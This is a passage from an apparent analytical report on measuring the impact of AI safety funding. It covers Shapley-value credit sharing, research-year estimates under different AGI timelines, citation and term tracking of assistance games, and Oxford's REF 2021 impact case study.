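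An academic group that admits two doctoral students a year can still study its near misses case by case. The supervisor will often know where her strongest rejected applicants went. If most of them joined other safety groups, her group probably made less difference than if they had gone off to study something else.

### Sharing one career among several contributors

Open Philanthropy could also count some researchers twice, under both the fellowship and its grants to the Berkeley centre. Hendrycks and Smitha Milli, who won a fellowship in 2019, were also doctoral students at the centre.

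Suppose that Ines needed a PhD place and at least one of two fellowships, A and B, to reach her safety job, and that she had all three. Without the PhD place she wouldn't have got the job, so its counterfactual impact is 1 career. Without fellowship A she would still have had B, so A's impact is 0, and B's is 0 for the same reason. Yet without both fellowships, she wouldn't have got the job. If she had needed all three, each would have had an impact of 1 career, adding up to three careers when there was only one.

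The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way of dividing the credit so that it always adds up to the total. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, proposed it to charitable funders as an improvement on simple counterfactuals. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and give the credit to whoever completes the set that makes the outcome possible. Then average over every order in which they could have arrived. For Ines there are six:

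| Order of arrival | Who makes the career possible |
|---|---|
| PhD place, A, B | A |
| PhD place, B, A | B |
| A, PhD place, B | PhD place |
| A, B, PhD place | PhD place |
| B, PhD place, A | PhD place |
| B, A, PhD place | PhD place |

The PhD place is decisive in four orders out of six, so it gets 2/3 of the credit, and each fellowship gets 1/6. In general, with *n* contributors,

*share of i* = (1 ÷ *n*!) × Σ(*value once i has joined* − *value just before*)

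where the sum runs over all *n*! orders. This is the only rule that adds up to the total, treats interchangeable contributors equally, gives nothing to a contributor who never makes a difference, and gives the same answer whether two projects are assessed together or separately.

Sempere's strongest argument for Shapley values concerns donors who have not yet decided what to fund. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. They could jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each could fund a separate project worth 10. If each expects the other to join and takes credit for the whole difference that joining makes, both will prefer the joint project, which they count as 15 rather than 10, and the total good done is 15. If they use Shapley values, each counts the joint project as only 7.5, so they choose the separate projects and the total is 20.

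He also applies the formula to hiring. Suppose a job can go to any of *n* equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation that created the job gets *n*/(*n* + 1) of the credit, and the applicants share the rest. With one applicant the split is even. With two, the organisation gets 2/3 and each applicant 1/6, as in Ines's case. (Sempere gives the organisation 85.7% for seven applicants, but that is the figure for six, and the correct figure is 87.5%.) As training programmes turn out more qualified people for the same number of jobs, they get less credit for each placement and whoever creates the jobs gets more.

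*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about cooperation. That is too strong, because following Shapley values can lead a funder to waste money once other funders have committed. Suppose fellowship A has already promised to support Ines. Fellowship B can either pay her as well or support another student who has a PhD place but no money. B thinks Ines's career will be worth four times as much as the other student's. If the other career is worth 1, B's Shapley share is 4 × 1/6, or 0.67, for Ines and 0.5 for the other student. If B went by these shares, it would pay Ines, who doesn't need the money, and the other student would drop out.

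Defenders of the formula reply that the example misapplies it. Since A's decision is final, B should take A's money as given and leave A out of the list of contributors. B then adds nothing to Ines's career in any order, so it supports the other student. This fixes the example, but only by returning to the ordinary counterfactual question of what B's money would change. A better reply applies to large funders, whose decisions others watch. If B always withdraws when A pays, A may learn to wait for B to pay, so A's decision is less final than it looked.

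The shares also depend on how finely one divides the contributors. If Ines's PhD place is counted as two necessary contributors, a supervisor and a university, each gets 5/12. Their combined share rises from 2/3 to 5/6, and each fellowship's share halves to 1/12, although the facts of her case are the same. Sempere found the same effect in an invented vaccination campaign. A charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies. If funding depended on these shares, a university would have a good reason to list its department, doctoral school and computing service separately.

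An evaluator using the Shapley formula still has to estimate what would have happened with every possible combination of contributors. Three contributors have eight possible combinations and ten have 1,024, almost none of which ever occurred. BlueDot found it hard to judge even one. Shapley shares are a sensible convention for a few funders who want to report past results without counting the same person several times, as long as they first agree on the list of contributors. When choosing its next grant, a funder should ask what its money would change, given what others have already decided or are likely to do in response.

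### From a career to years of useful research

Even after dividing the credit for a researcher's career perfectly, a funder still has to convert its share into a benefit it can compare with the cost. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* attempts this with models built for the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs. It covers an undergraduate course, a university student group, research stipends for undergraduates and the Atlas Fellowship, a rationality programme with some AI safety content. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic about as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool). Work by less experienced people or on less relevant topics counts for less. The models, which are meant to support decisions rather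 than settle them, cover only technical research, so a graduate who went into policy would add nothing to the estimated benefit.

The basic calculation adds up a person's future years:

*value* = Σ(*extra chance of doing safety research that year* × *quality of the work* × *chance that it arrives in time*)

The first term is the counterfactual difference, which BlueDot and the NIH studies tried to estimate. The second term depends partly on taste. In the models, a scientist's year is worth about ten times a PhD student's, and the explanation relies partly on citation counts. In the comments on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs*, a reader asked where the factor of ten came from, because every ability setting he could find in the published code was one.

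The third term depends on when advanced AI arrives, since safety research that comes too late to affect how people build it is worth much less. Forecasters disagree widely. In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus showed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel, assuming such a system arrives before 2100. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, because the institute asked about AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

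Suppose two people enter AI safety at the start of 2027, and neither would have done so without help. One begins a five-year doctorate and counts for 0.1 a year as a student and 1 a year afterwards. The other takes a short course, starts work at once and counts for 0.5 a year throughout (an invented but plausible figure). Research counts fully until the end of the forecast year and not at all after it.

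| Research counts until the end of | Doctoral student | Short-course trainee |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 1.5 research years | 3 research years |
| 2050 | 19.5 research years | 12 research years |

The short course is twice as good as the doctorate if the earlier date, 2032, is right, but much worse if the later one is. A funder unsure which date is right could weight the two results by their probabilities, and would then prefer the short course only if they were more than 83% confident in 2032. That threshold would be lower if a year of research were worth more in the early scenario, which is plausible because fewer people would have had time to work on the problem.

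The result for 2032 also depends heavily on the factor of ten. If a doctoral student's year is worth half of a scientist's instead of a tenth, the student produces 3.5 research years by the end of 2032, more than the trainee. This assumption is reasonable for some students, since people who haven't finished their degrees do much of the work that academic safety groups publish.

A sharp deadline is unrealistic, so a funder might prefer to discount each year's work by the chance that time has already run out. If there is a 10% chance each year of time running out, research in the sixth year, the first after a five-year doctorate, keeps 59% of its value (0.9⁵). At 20% a year, it keeps 33%.

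Deadlines also change the relative value of helping people who would have entered the field anyway. Suppose a course with BlueDot's results finished at the start of 2027, changed 20 careers and brought another 85 people into the field six months early. The 85 would gain 42.5 years of work in total, whichever forecast is right. The 20 would contribute 120 years by the end of 2032, or 480 by the end of 2050. Earlier entry would therefore account for about a quarter of the course's benefit with the 2032 deadline, and 8% with the 2050 one.

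## How the idea of assistance games spread

Payrolls, surveys and comparisons of applicants track people, but an idea can spread without anyone changing jobs. To find concept uptake, a funder mostly has to work from text. It can count the papers that cite an idea, count the papers that use its words, or look for changes in how other people write. These methods would miss the engineer who heard Ines speak, because his team published nothing, but they may detect others like him. Assistance games, the subject of much of the Berkeley centre's research, are a good test case because they have a clear starting paper and a distinctive name.

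### A machine that has to learn what someone wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described the first assistance game, in which the machine has to learn the preferences of the person it is helping. The title comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act, assumes they are acting well, and infers the goal that would explain their actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with building a helpful robot this way. A robot that watches people make coffee might learn the goal of getting coffee for itself. People who make coffee efficiently are also poor teachers, since they don't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

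Their solution is a two-player game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, written as *θ*. The human knows *θ*, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. The robot can reliably get a high reward only by finding out what the human wants, so it has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach.

One of their examples involves making office supplies:

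*reward* = *θ* × *paperclips* + (1 − *θ*) × *staples*

The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips and assumes she chose as she would alone learns only that *θ* is at least 0.5. If it considered all values equally likely at first, it will then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 in the first round to gain 3.2 in the second.

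The Berkeley researchers then extended the idea. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a much faster way to solve these games and dropped the assumption that the human always acts rationally. Russell lists other extensions, including a proof that a machine playing such a game lets people switch it off, and versions in which people are unsure of their own preferences. By 2022 he was calling the original game and its extensions "assistance games".

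The original paper dates from June 2016, two months before Open Philanthropy recommended the grant that launched the centre, so it would have existed without the centre. The centre can claim some credit for the follow-up papers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point to an earlier model, published by Fern and others in 2014, in which a machine helps someone with a hidden goal. They describe it as a special case of their own model. The main difference is that the earlier model treats the person as part of the environment, so she has no reason to teach the machine her goal.

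### Counting citations, and choosing what to divide by

The simplest measure of uptake is the number of papers that cite the 2016 paper. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and authors in some fields cite more than in others, so evaluators often use a field-normalised score:

*score* = *citations of the paper* ÷ *average citations of papers from the same field and year*

A score of 2 means twice the average. When an idea crosses fields, the hard part is choosing one. The conference page for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper gives its keywords as ranking and preference learning, game theory and econometrics, and active learning. Safety isn't among them. Suppose the paper has 600 citations. All the numbers in this table are invented:

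| Field chosen | Average citations, papers from 2016 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 60 | 10 |
| Preference learning | 40 | 15 |
| Game theory | 20 | 30 |

A group that chose its own comparison field could triple its score without gaining any readers. Published averages suggest that the choice matters in practice too. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which maps research around the world, reports that the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. The same safety paper would therefore score 1.75 times as high against AI in general as against other safety papers. These averages pool articles from 2018 to 2023, so they illustrate the gap, but an evaluator couldn't use them to score a paper from 2016.

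A few highly cited papers also raise the average. ETO's *AI safety* covers articles from 2019 to 2024, including 11,829 with an American author. Of these, 1,643 (14%) were among the most cited tenth of safety articles worldwide, and they received about 68% of the American articles' citations. A paper that scores slightly below 1 may therefore have more citations than most papers in its field, so an evaluator should report its percentile as well.

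Berkeley's safety articles average 84.4 citations, compared with an American average of 48.1. A funder can learn little about the Berkeley centre from this, because ETO counts the whole university and defines safety very broadly, including security and related concerns.

### Who cites the paper, and why

Citations from the group that wrote a paper are weak evidence that outsiders use it. The 2018 sequel had six authors, all at Berkeley, and three of them had worked on the original. Its citation of the original shows that the group kept developing the idea, but it doesn't count as concept uptake.

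An evaluator can sort citing papers by whether any author belonged to the group when the paper came out, had already left it, or was never a member. The results depend on who counts as a member. Russell reported nine faculty investigators and 18 affiliate faculty in 2022, and treating the affiliates as outsiders would make the idea look more widely used. Alumni citations need a separate category because they reflect both the spread of the idea and the movement of people who already worked on it. If Hadfield-Menell cites the 2016 paper while at MIT, a funder that has already credited the centre with his career should not credit it again for his citations.

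The reason for the citation matters as well. Many authors only mention a paper once in a list of related work, while others discuss it seriously. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), for example, describes how the human and robot take turns in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), then sets out a different problem in which the two may need to do entirely different tasks. A researcher who proves a theorem about the 2016 model or runs its algorithm makes even more use of it. Someone has to read the citing papers to tell these uses apart, but a sample is enough.

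In an invented example, 1,000 papers cite the original paper, and 750 of them have no author from the group or its alumni. An evaluator reads 100 of the 750 at random and finds that 60 mention the original in passing, 30 discuss it and 10 build on it. The best estimate is that 75 outside papers build on the idea, though with a sample of 100 the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 130. This number is a better measure of uptake than the 1,000 total citations, and even the top of its range is far lower.

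### What maps of the literature leave out

A funder can use an existing map of the field instead of starting from one paper. ETO trained a machine learning model to find safety articles among English-language research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) filtered papers from 12 conferences with keywords and then with a language model.

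| Map | Texts | Safety papers found |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language articles, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixing safety and ethics |

ETO puts safety at about 2% of AI research from 2018 to 2023. At the three conferences, the share from 2019 to 2023 was 0.9% (215 of 22,661 papers). Much of the difference comes from the texts covered, but the definition of safety research matters too. ETO acknowledges in its *Documentation* that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a particular article is safety research.

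None of these maps includes the 2016 paper, because they all start later. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes moving the map's window from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024, which excludes the 2018 sequel as well. A map with a moving window can show how active a field is now, but it gradually loses the papers that started it. Both conference maps also omit three of the six conferences where Russell said the centre tried to publish: the main conference on human-robot interaction and two general AI conferences. The robotics omission matters because people who build robots are among the most likely users of assistance games.

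Literature reviews have gaps for other reasons. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found 128 papers through a search and its first screening, then another 44 by checking those papers' reference lists. The search had missed at least a quarter of the relevant papers the review found. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) avoids search terms by following references outwards from four well-known papers until it has 100. But a paper close to one of the four is much more likely to be included, so a funder can't use the sample to judge whether that part of the field is central.

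Maps can also show how closed a field is. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorships and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within AI safety or within AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

The 83.1% probably makes the two sides look more separate than they are. The network contains only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of those authors had both safety and ethics keywords in their work. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), which combine to exactly 83.1% if every author belongs to one side or the other. They therefore seem either to have left out the mixed authors or to have assigned each of them to a side. The 51% may overstate the overlap, since a single keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed.

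More importantly, people can use an idea without writing a paper with its inventors. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship partly because citations are a noisy sign of how researchers receive each other's ideas. That is reasonable for a study of collaboration, but a funder interested in assistance games would need to know whether ethicists and roboticists cite or use the idea.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes a little closer by checking whether each safety paper had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. Five of the nine papers did in 2019, as did 150 of the 954 whose text was available in 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from papers without such a link. A funder would hope to see this pattern if ideas had spread beyond the groups it pays for, but it would also appear if language models had drawn new people to the subject, or if researchers had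 begun to describe their existing work as safety.

### Tracking the words

Term tracking means counting how often chosen words or phrases appear in a body of text over time, whether or not anyone cites a source. The first step is to list the variants of an idea's name, because the name often changes.

| Phrase | Why include it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", "cooperative IRL", "CIRL" | The original name and its short forms | The initials may mean something else in another field |
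| "Assistance game", "assistance games" | The later name | An ordinary sentence about help in a game could match |
| "Off-switch game" | A well-known sequel | Some authors discuss switching machines off without using the model |
| "Inverse reward design" | Related work by the same researchers | It may belong to a different idea |

Even people close to the work differ on whether inverse reward design belongs under assistance games. In an interview with Hadfield-Menell, the podcast AXRP (2021) grouped it with his papers on assistance games, while Russell's 2022 report lists the two as separate topics. The evaluator should publish the count with and without the phrase "inverse reward design".

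Funders should choose texts according to the kind of uptake they care about. Research papers can show academic use. Company reports and patents might show use in products, but frontier labs restrict what their staff publish, so a lack of mentions there is weak evidence that the ideas went unused. News stories are a poor choice. In 2021 Russell gave the Reith Lectures, a BBC series that reached tens of millions of people, and coverage of them could have increased mentions of his ideas even if no engineer used them. The podcast is also poor evidence because its host, Daniel Filan, launched it while he was at the Berkeley centre.

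The evaluator also needs a baseline because the number of safety papers has grown quickly. Suppose "assistance game" appeared in three conference papers on safety in 2023 and 12 in 2026. These counts are invented, but the totals below are real.

| Measure | 2023 | 2026 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using the phrase (invented) | 3 | 12 | Four times as many |
| Share of safety papers | 3.0% of 101 | 1.2% of 999 | Down by more than half |
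| Share of all accepted papers | 0.05% of 6,619 | 0.10% of 11,979 | More than doubled |

The idea is becoming less influential within AI safety and more influential within machine learning. The last row is more relevant if the funder hoped to make safety a normal part of AI research, and the middle row is more relevant if it wants to know whether safety researchers still find the idea useful.

### When nobody needs to cite an idea any more

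Very successful ideas can lose citations because everyone knows them. A physicist who mentions general relativity rarely cites Einstein's paper of 1915. The sociologist Robert Merton named this obliteration by incorporation in 1968. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured it in about 700,000 physics papers. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the passages where authors cite a paper, and used a statistical model to sort the phrases and cited papers into topics.
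2. They called a phrase a catchphrase if more than 95% of its uses belonged to one topic. "Quantum discord", for example, qualified with 1,916 uses out of 1,919.
3. They called a paper foundational if it accounted for more than 5% of its topic.
4. They recorded a hidden citation whenever a later paper used the catchphrase without citing any of the foundational papers.

Meng and colleagues found 343 topics with hidden citations. On average, a foundational paper had 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one, so counting only references would miss about half of its detectable credit. The ratio was much higher for some papers, such as the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, which had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. They treat these figures for single papers as provisional, because the method works on topics and then has to divide the credit among papers.

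The more often the literature mentioned an idea, the less likely authors were to cite its source (a correlation of −0.61). An idea's existing citation count made almost no difference (0.02). The chance that a paper mentioning an idea would also cite its source fell by roughly 20% over 20 years. If assistance games became a standard part of AI, their citation count could therefore level off just as the idea reached the most people.

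Some hidden citations still give indirect credit. Around 60% led back to the original paper in two steps, because the author had cited another paper that cited it. Citing a book can also be miscounted as lost credit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 papers mention assistance games, of which 180 cite the 2016 paper, 70 cite only Russell's popular book *Human Compatible* and 50 cite neither. Meng and colleagues' rule would record 120 hidden citations, though 70 of those papers credit one of the inventors by citing his book.

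Their results also suggest caution about the list of variants. For 78.8% of foundational papers, the catchphrase appears in neither the title nor the abstract, which suggests that other researchers usually chose it. "Assistance game" is also missing from the title and abstract of the 2016 paper, but the Berkeley researchers promoted that name themselves. An evaluator who searched only for the paper's own words would miss much of the later discussion.

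A funder can't allow for hidden citations by doubling every citation count, because the ratio varies too much. *Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (2024) used a simpler version of the method on 500 biobanks, which are stores of biological samples and health data. It searched for papers that named a biobank in the title, abstract or acknowledgements without citing its main article. On average, a biobank's reach was 13 times its citation count. Biobanks have unusual proper names and researchers often thank them, so the figure may be a fair guide for a safety group's named dataset, but not for a concept.

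### Why "alignment" is too vague to track

"Alignment" would fail the test for a catchphrase because it is used for several topics. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings: an aligned system may be one that reliably does what its developers and users want, one that doesn't make social problems worse, or one that won't pursue goals that could lead it to take control from people. Some researchers also use "aligning" a vision model to mean getting it to describe pictures accurately.

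These meanings can conflict. A method that stops a chatbot from inventing facts improves alignment in the first sense, but someone worried about a takeover may object because it makes the system more competent without making its goals safer. A rising count of the word "alignment" could therefore reflect progress that some funders want but others fear.

The history of the word makes it harder still to credit one group. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" appeared around 2016 in research on AI takeover, and academics and companies later picked it up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also wrote about the "value alignment problem" in 2016. A later author who writes "alignment" could have got it from any of these people, or from someone who had never heard of them. The evaluator would have to read a sample of the passages and sort them by what "alignment" means in each, but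 would still not know where each author picked up the word.

Another approach looks at vocabulary as a whole. Meng and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Gerow and others, *Measuring discursive influence across scholarship*, which belongs to this line of work. The evaluator models which words papers on a topic use each year, then looks for earlier papers whose wording anticipated the change. Suppose that papers on learning from people used "teach" twice per 10,000 words in 2015 and six times in 2019, while "expert" fell from eight to five. A 2016 paper that used "teach" often and "expert" rarely would score well, even if nobody cited it or used its catchphrase. (These word counts are invented.)

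This method could detect uptake that the others miss, but a paper would score well for being early even if no one had read it. If five papers in 2016 used the same new words, funders could not tell from this method which of them had persuaded people. It is best for listing papers worth asking about.

### Did training from human feedback come from Berkeley?

Supporters of assistance games could claim, at most, that the idea led to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies have used to make language models follow instructions. They might argue that in 2016 Berkeley researchers proposed machines that learn what people want, and that companies were training such machines a year later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which showed that the approach could work on difficult tasks, is a good paper to test this claim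 against.

In their method, a person watches two clips of a machine's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward, *R*:

*chance that the person prefers clip 1* = e^*R*₁ ÷ (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

If clip 1's reward is one point higher than clip 2's, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is 73%. The machine then practises earning as much predicted reward as it can. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

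"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" had six authors, none of whom had worked on Berkeley's 2016 paper, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning". Two gave OpenAI as their employer, three gave DeepMind, and one listed no organisation. But they wrote that their work could be seen as a specific instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human can act only by stating preferences.

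Christiano and colleagues cited other sources for the method itself. They followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues' 2012 and 2014 papers, and their way of collecting people's judgements closely followed a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues. The formula goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Most of the main parts of the method were therefore in print before June 2016, and Christiano and colleagues described their own contribution as scaling them up to modern deep learning.

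Seven of the 45 references list at least one of the four Berkeley authors, but only one of the seven is about assistance games. Another, a 2015 paper co-written by Pieter Abbeel, describes an algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used to train their simulated robots. This is the clearest practical use of anything by the four, but the algorithm has nothing to do with assistance games, and the paper came out before the centre existed. A funder that counted all seven references as uptake of the centre's ideas would be wrong about most of them.

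The evidence shows that Christiano and colleagues had read the 2016 Berkeley paper and thought it described their problem more generally. It doesn't support the claim that their method came from the paper, but it doesn't rule out some influence either, because a reference list includes only what authors remember and choose to credit. The paper, or a conversation with one of its authors, might have persuaded them that the problem was worth working on. The best way to find out would be to ask them what they were already doing in early 2016 and to look at any drafts or emails from that time.

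Funders should be especially careful when a framework is very general, because it can describe work that its inventors did nothing to bring about. Russell reported that the centre had formally shown that assistance games can describe many problems that other safety groups study. That result is useful mathematics and may help people see what their projects have in common, but it does not show that the centre influenced those projects.

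The 2017 experiments were also on video games and simulated robots. An evaluator would have to repeat this check for every later step, starting with the papers that first applied the method to language, to credit Berkeley with the training of today's chatbots.

### Safety labels on other work

Once a funder rewards any of these measures, researchers can raise their scores more easily by changing their wording than by changing their research. Suppose a team works on making image classifiers harder to fool, and a funder announces that it will count safety papers. The team then adds a sentence about advanced AI to each abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a language model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so that sentence might be enough to change the result.

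If funders based rewards on term tracking, groups would have a reason to invent names for ideas that didn't need them, because unusual names are easier to count. They would also have a reason to avoid "alignment", even where it was the clearest word.

Critics call it "safetywashing" when people present ordinary AI work as safety work. Roytburg and Miller mention a related use of the word, for treating benchmark scores and tests by simulated attackers as a substitute for asking whether a system meets ethical standards. It is unclear how common either practice is. At the three conferences, safety papers with no known link to a safety organisation or funder rose from four in 2019 to 804 in 2026. Relabelling could explain part of that rise, but so could sincere interest in systems that had become much more powerful. The two largest subjects over the whole period were interpretability, which tries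 to explain what happens inside a model, and methods for training models to behave as intended. Both are useful for safety and for making better products, so readers can't tell from a paper's subject why someone wrote it.

A funder could test for relabelling by taking papers a team wrote before and after the funder announced the reward, removing every sentence that mentions safety, and asking independent readers to judge the problems, methods and experiments that remain. If the readers can't tell the earlier papers from the later ones, the reward has changed only how the team labels its research. The work may still be valuable, since a classifier's robustness doesn't depend on what the team calls it.

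Benchmarks need a separate test, because a group can get credit for concept uptake when companies adopt one it created. The evaluator can compare models' scores on the safety benchmark with their scores on general tests of ability. Suppose the correlation across 20 models is 0.9. General ability would then account for 81% of the variation in the safety scores (0.9²), and companies could expect to improve on the benchmark just by building more capable models. Wide use of such a benchmark would be very little evidence that the group had made anyone's models safer.

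## How Oxford and Cambridge claimed credit in the UK's Research Excellence Framework

The engineer didn't publish his fix, so there is no text to count, but Ines's university could write an account of it and ask him to confirm it. The UK's higher education funding bodies collect accounts like this, called impact case studies, in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of university research. For REF 2021, Oxford and Cambridge each submitted one about catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

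### How a panel judges a case study

Universities submit their research by subject, such as philosophy, and a panel of experts grades it. In 2021, impact made up 25% of the result, according to the University of Northampton's *REF2021 Research Impact*. Research outputs, such as papers and books, made up 60%, and the research environment 15%.

Sheffield Hallam University's *Guidance documents for impact case studies* (2019) reproduces the official rules. The process had four main steps:

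1. The department chose its strongest examples. One with fewer than 20 researchers needed two, and larger departments needed more.
2. It wrote up to five pages on each, explaining the research, its effects and how one led to the other. The template had room for about six references to the research and ten sources that could confirm the effects.
3. The panel checked that each case was eligible. The university's own staff must have done the research since 2000, and its quality had to be at least "recognised internationally". The effects had to fall between August 2013 and July 2020, which the funding bodies later extended to the end of 2020 because of the pandemic.
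4. The panel judged each case by its reach and significance, and combined the results into a profile for the whole submission.

St Mary's University (2019) defines reach as the extent or diversity of the people who benefit, and significance as how much the impact influenced or changed things such as their policies and performance. A safety method that one frontier lab adopts may have more significance than a book that mildly interests a million readers, even though the book has greater reach.

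The funding bodies use the grades to divide public research money among universities. After REF 2021, England's main formula gave four-star work, the top grade, four times the weight of three-star work, and gave lower grades no weight. The money goes to the university, which decides how to spend it. One case study makes only a small difference to a large department's result. REF 2021's *Impact case study database* lists eight from Oxford's philosophers. Impact counted for 25% of the subject's result, so if the eight counted equally, each was worth about 3%.

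### Which indirect benefits count

For the REF, impact means an effect beyond academia. A university can't claim impact for advancing academic knowledge, however useful the work is to other researchers. It can claim effects on students, even its own, but only if its research brought them about. Ines's case shows how uneven the result is for an academic safety group:

| Effect | Could it count as impact? | Reason |
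|---|---|---|
| The engineer's fix | Yes | It happened in a company, and he could confirm that the group's research helped |
| A company's use of Ines's training method | Only if staff shared in the research | The rules exclude research done solely by students |
| Ines's job at a company | Probably not | Her training got her the job, rather than a research finding |
| Academic papers that build on the group's idea | No | The effect is on academic research |
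| The younger student's choice of a safety topic | Probably not | He followed Ines's example, not the group's research |

The environment score covers some of what the impact score leaves out. For REF 2021, departments submitted separate data and written statements on their environment, reporting how many doctorates they had awarded and describing how they supported research students and their discipline. A department therefore got some credit for training many people, but it didn't have to report where those people went next. The score also covered the whole department, so a ten-person safety group in a large department would hardly affect it.

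The impact rules include the prevention of harm, which suits safety research. But the benefit must occur during the assessment period, so a department can't claim credit for work that might prevent a disaster in 2040.

They also contain a counterfactual test. Research "underpinned" an impact only if, without it, the impact would not have happened or would have been significantly smaller. If the panel thinks the research made no distinct and material contribution, it must grade the case as unclassified. This is stricter than asking whether a group contributed at all, but universities don't have to estimate how much difference the research made or compare it with anything, so the test's strictness depends on the panel.

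### Oxford's claims for *Superintelligence*

The University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* covers research at the Future of Humanity Institute, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is based mainly on *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller about the dangers of AI that far surpasses human abilities.

Oxford listed five other pieces of research: a 2017 paper by Bostrom on openness in AI development, a chapter he co-wrote on public policy for superintelligent AI, a 2016 paper with DeepMind on machines that people can safely interrupt, a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and a 2020 proposal for spreading the wealth that advanced AI might create.

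| Claim | Evidence Oxford offered | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| The book changed public understanding | Over 250,000 copies sold, translations into 31 languages, more than 7 million online views, press coverage, endorsements and readers' posts | Mostly exposure, with some changed minds |
| Staff informed policy on AI | Reports by two parliamentary committees and an all-party group | Use |
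| Staff influenced companies and other institutions | Records of talks, a press release, a report with OpenAI and OpenAI's response to it | Mostly exposure, with intended use at OpenAI |
| The book helped make AI safety a philanthropic cause | Two articles from Open Philanthropy and an email from its staff | Use, and some evidence of a counterfactual difference |

Oxford wrote that the book had "reached over 7,000,000 people". This figure appears to come from Bostrom's TED talk, which had 4.8 million views on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube. Views of a talk don't show how many people read the book, and one person can watch twice or stop after ten seconds. The sales figure is better evidence of interest, though people don't read every book they buy. The readers' posts come closer to showing that the book affected people. One reader said it made them want to change fields and work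 on controlling AI, and a funder would want to know whether they did.

The parliamentary evidence is stronger because anyone can check it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the institute, testified to a House of Commons committee, which recommended a standing commission on AI. Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee, which recommended more money for PhD places in AI. But these committees hear from many witnesses, and other universities could easily have asked for more PhD places. Oxford listed these examples under the heading "Changed policy regarding future of AI", although a committee's recommendation changes policy only if the government accepts it.

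Oxford cited records of Bostrom speaking to the Bank of England and the G30, an international group of financiers and economists, as evidence of influence on them. The records show that he shared his ideas with them, but not that those ideas changed any policy. The evidence about DeepMind includes a quotation from a co-author of the 2016 paper, who called it a pleasure to work with the institute's Stuart Armstrong. The quotation came from a press release on the institute's website, though the REF asks for sources outside the university.

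OpenAI is a better example, because it said it would adopt several recommendations from a 2020 report that institute staff had helped write. But OpenAI led that report, so the advice was partly its own. Oxford described the Oxford contributors as researchers "led by Miles Brundage", but according to its own staff list, he left in August 2018, about 20 months before the report came out.

The best evidence is that in 2016 the head of Open Philanthropy, a funder, publicly named *Superintelligence* as one of the things that had convinced him that the risk from advanced AI was important. He was explaining his own decision, four years before Oxford gathered its evidence, so he had no reason to shape his account to suit the REF. But the book was only one of several reasons he gave, so he might have reached the same view without it. The email from Open Philanthropy's staff, which called the institute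 an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner", is weaker evidence because Oxford received it in October 2020, when it needed testimonials.

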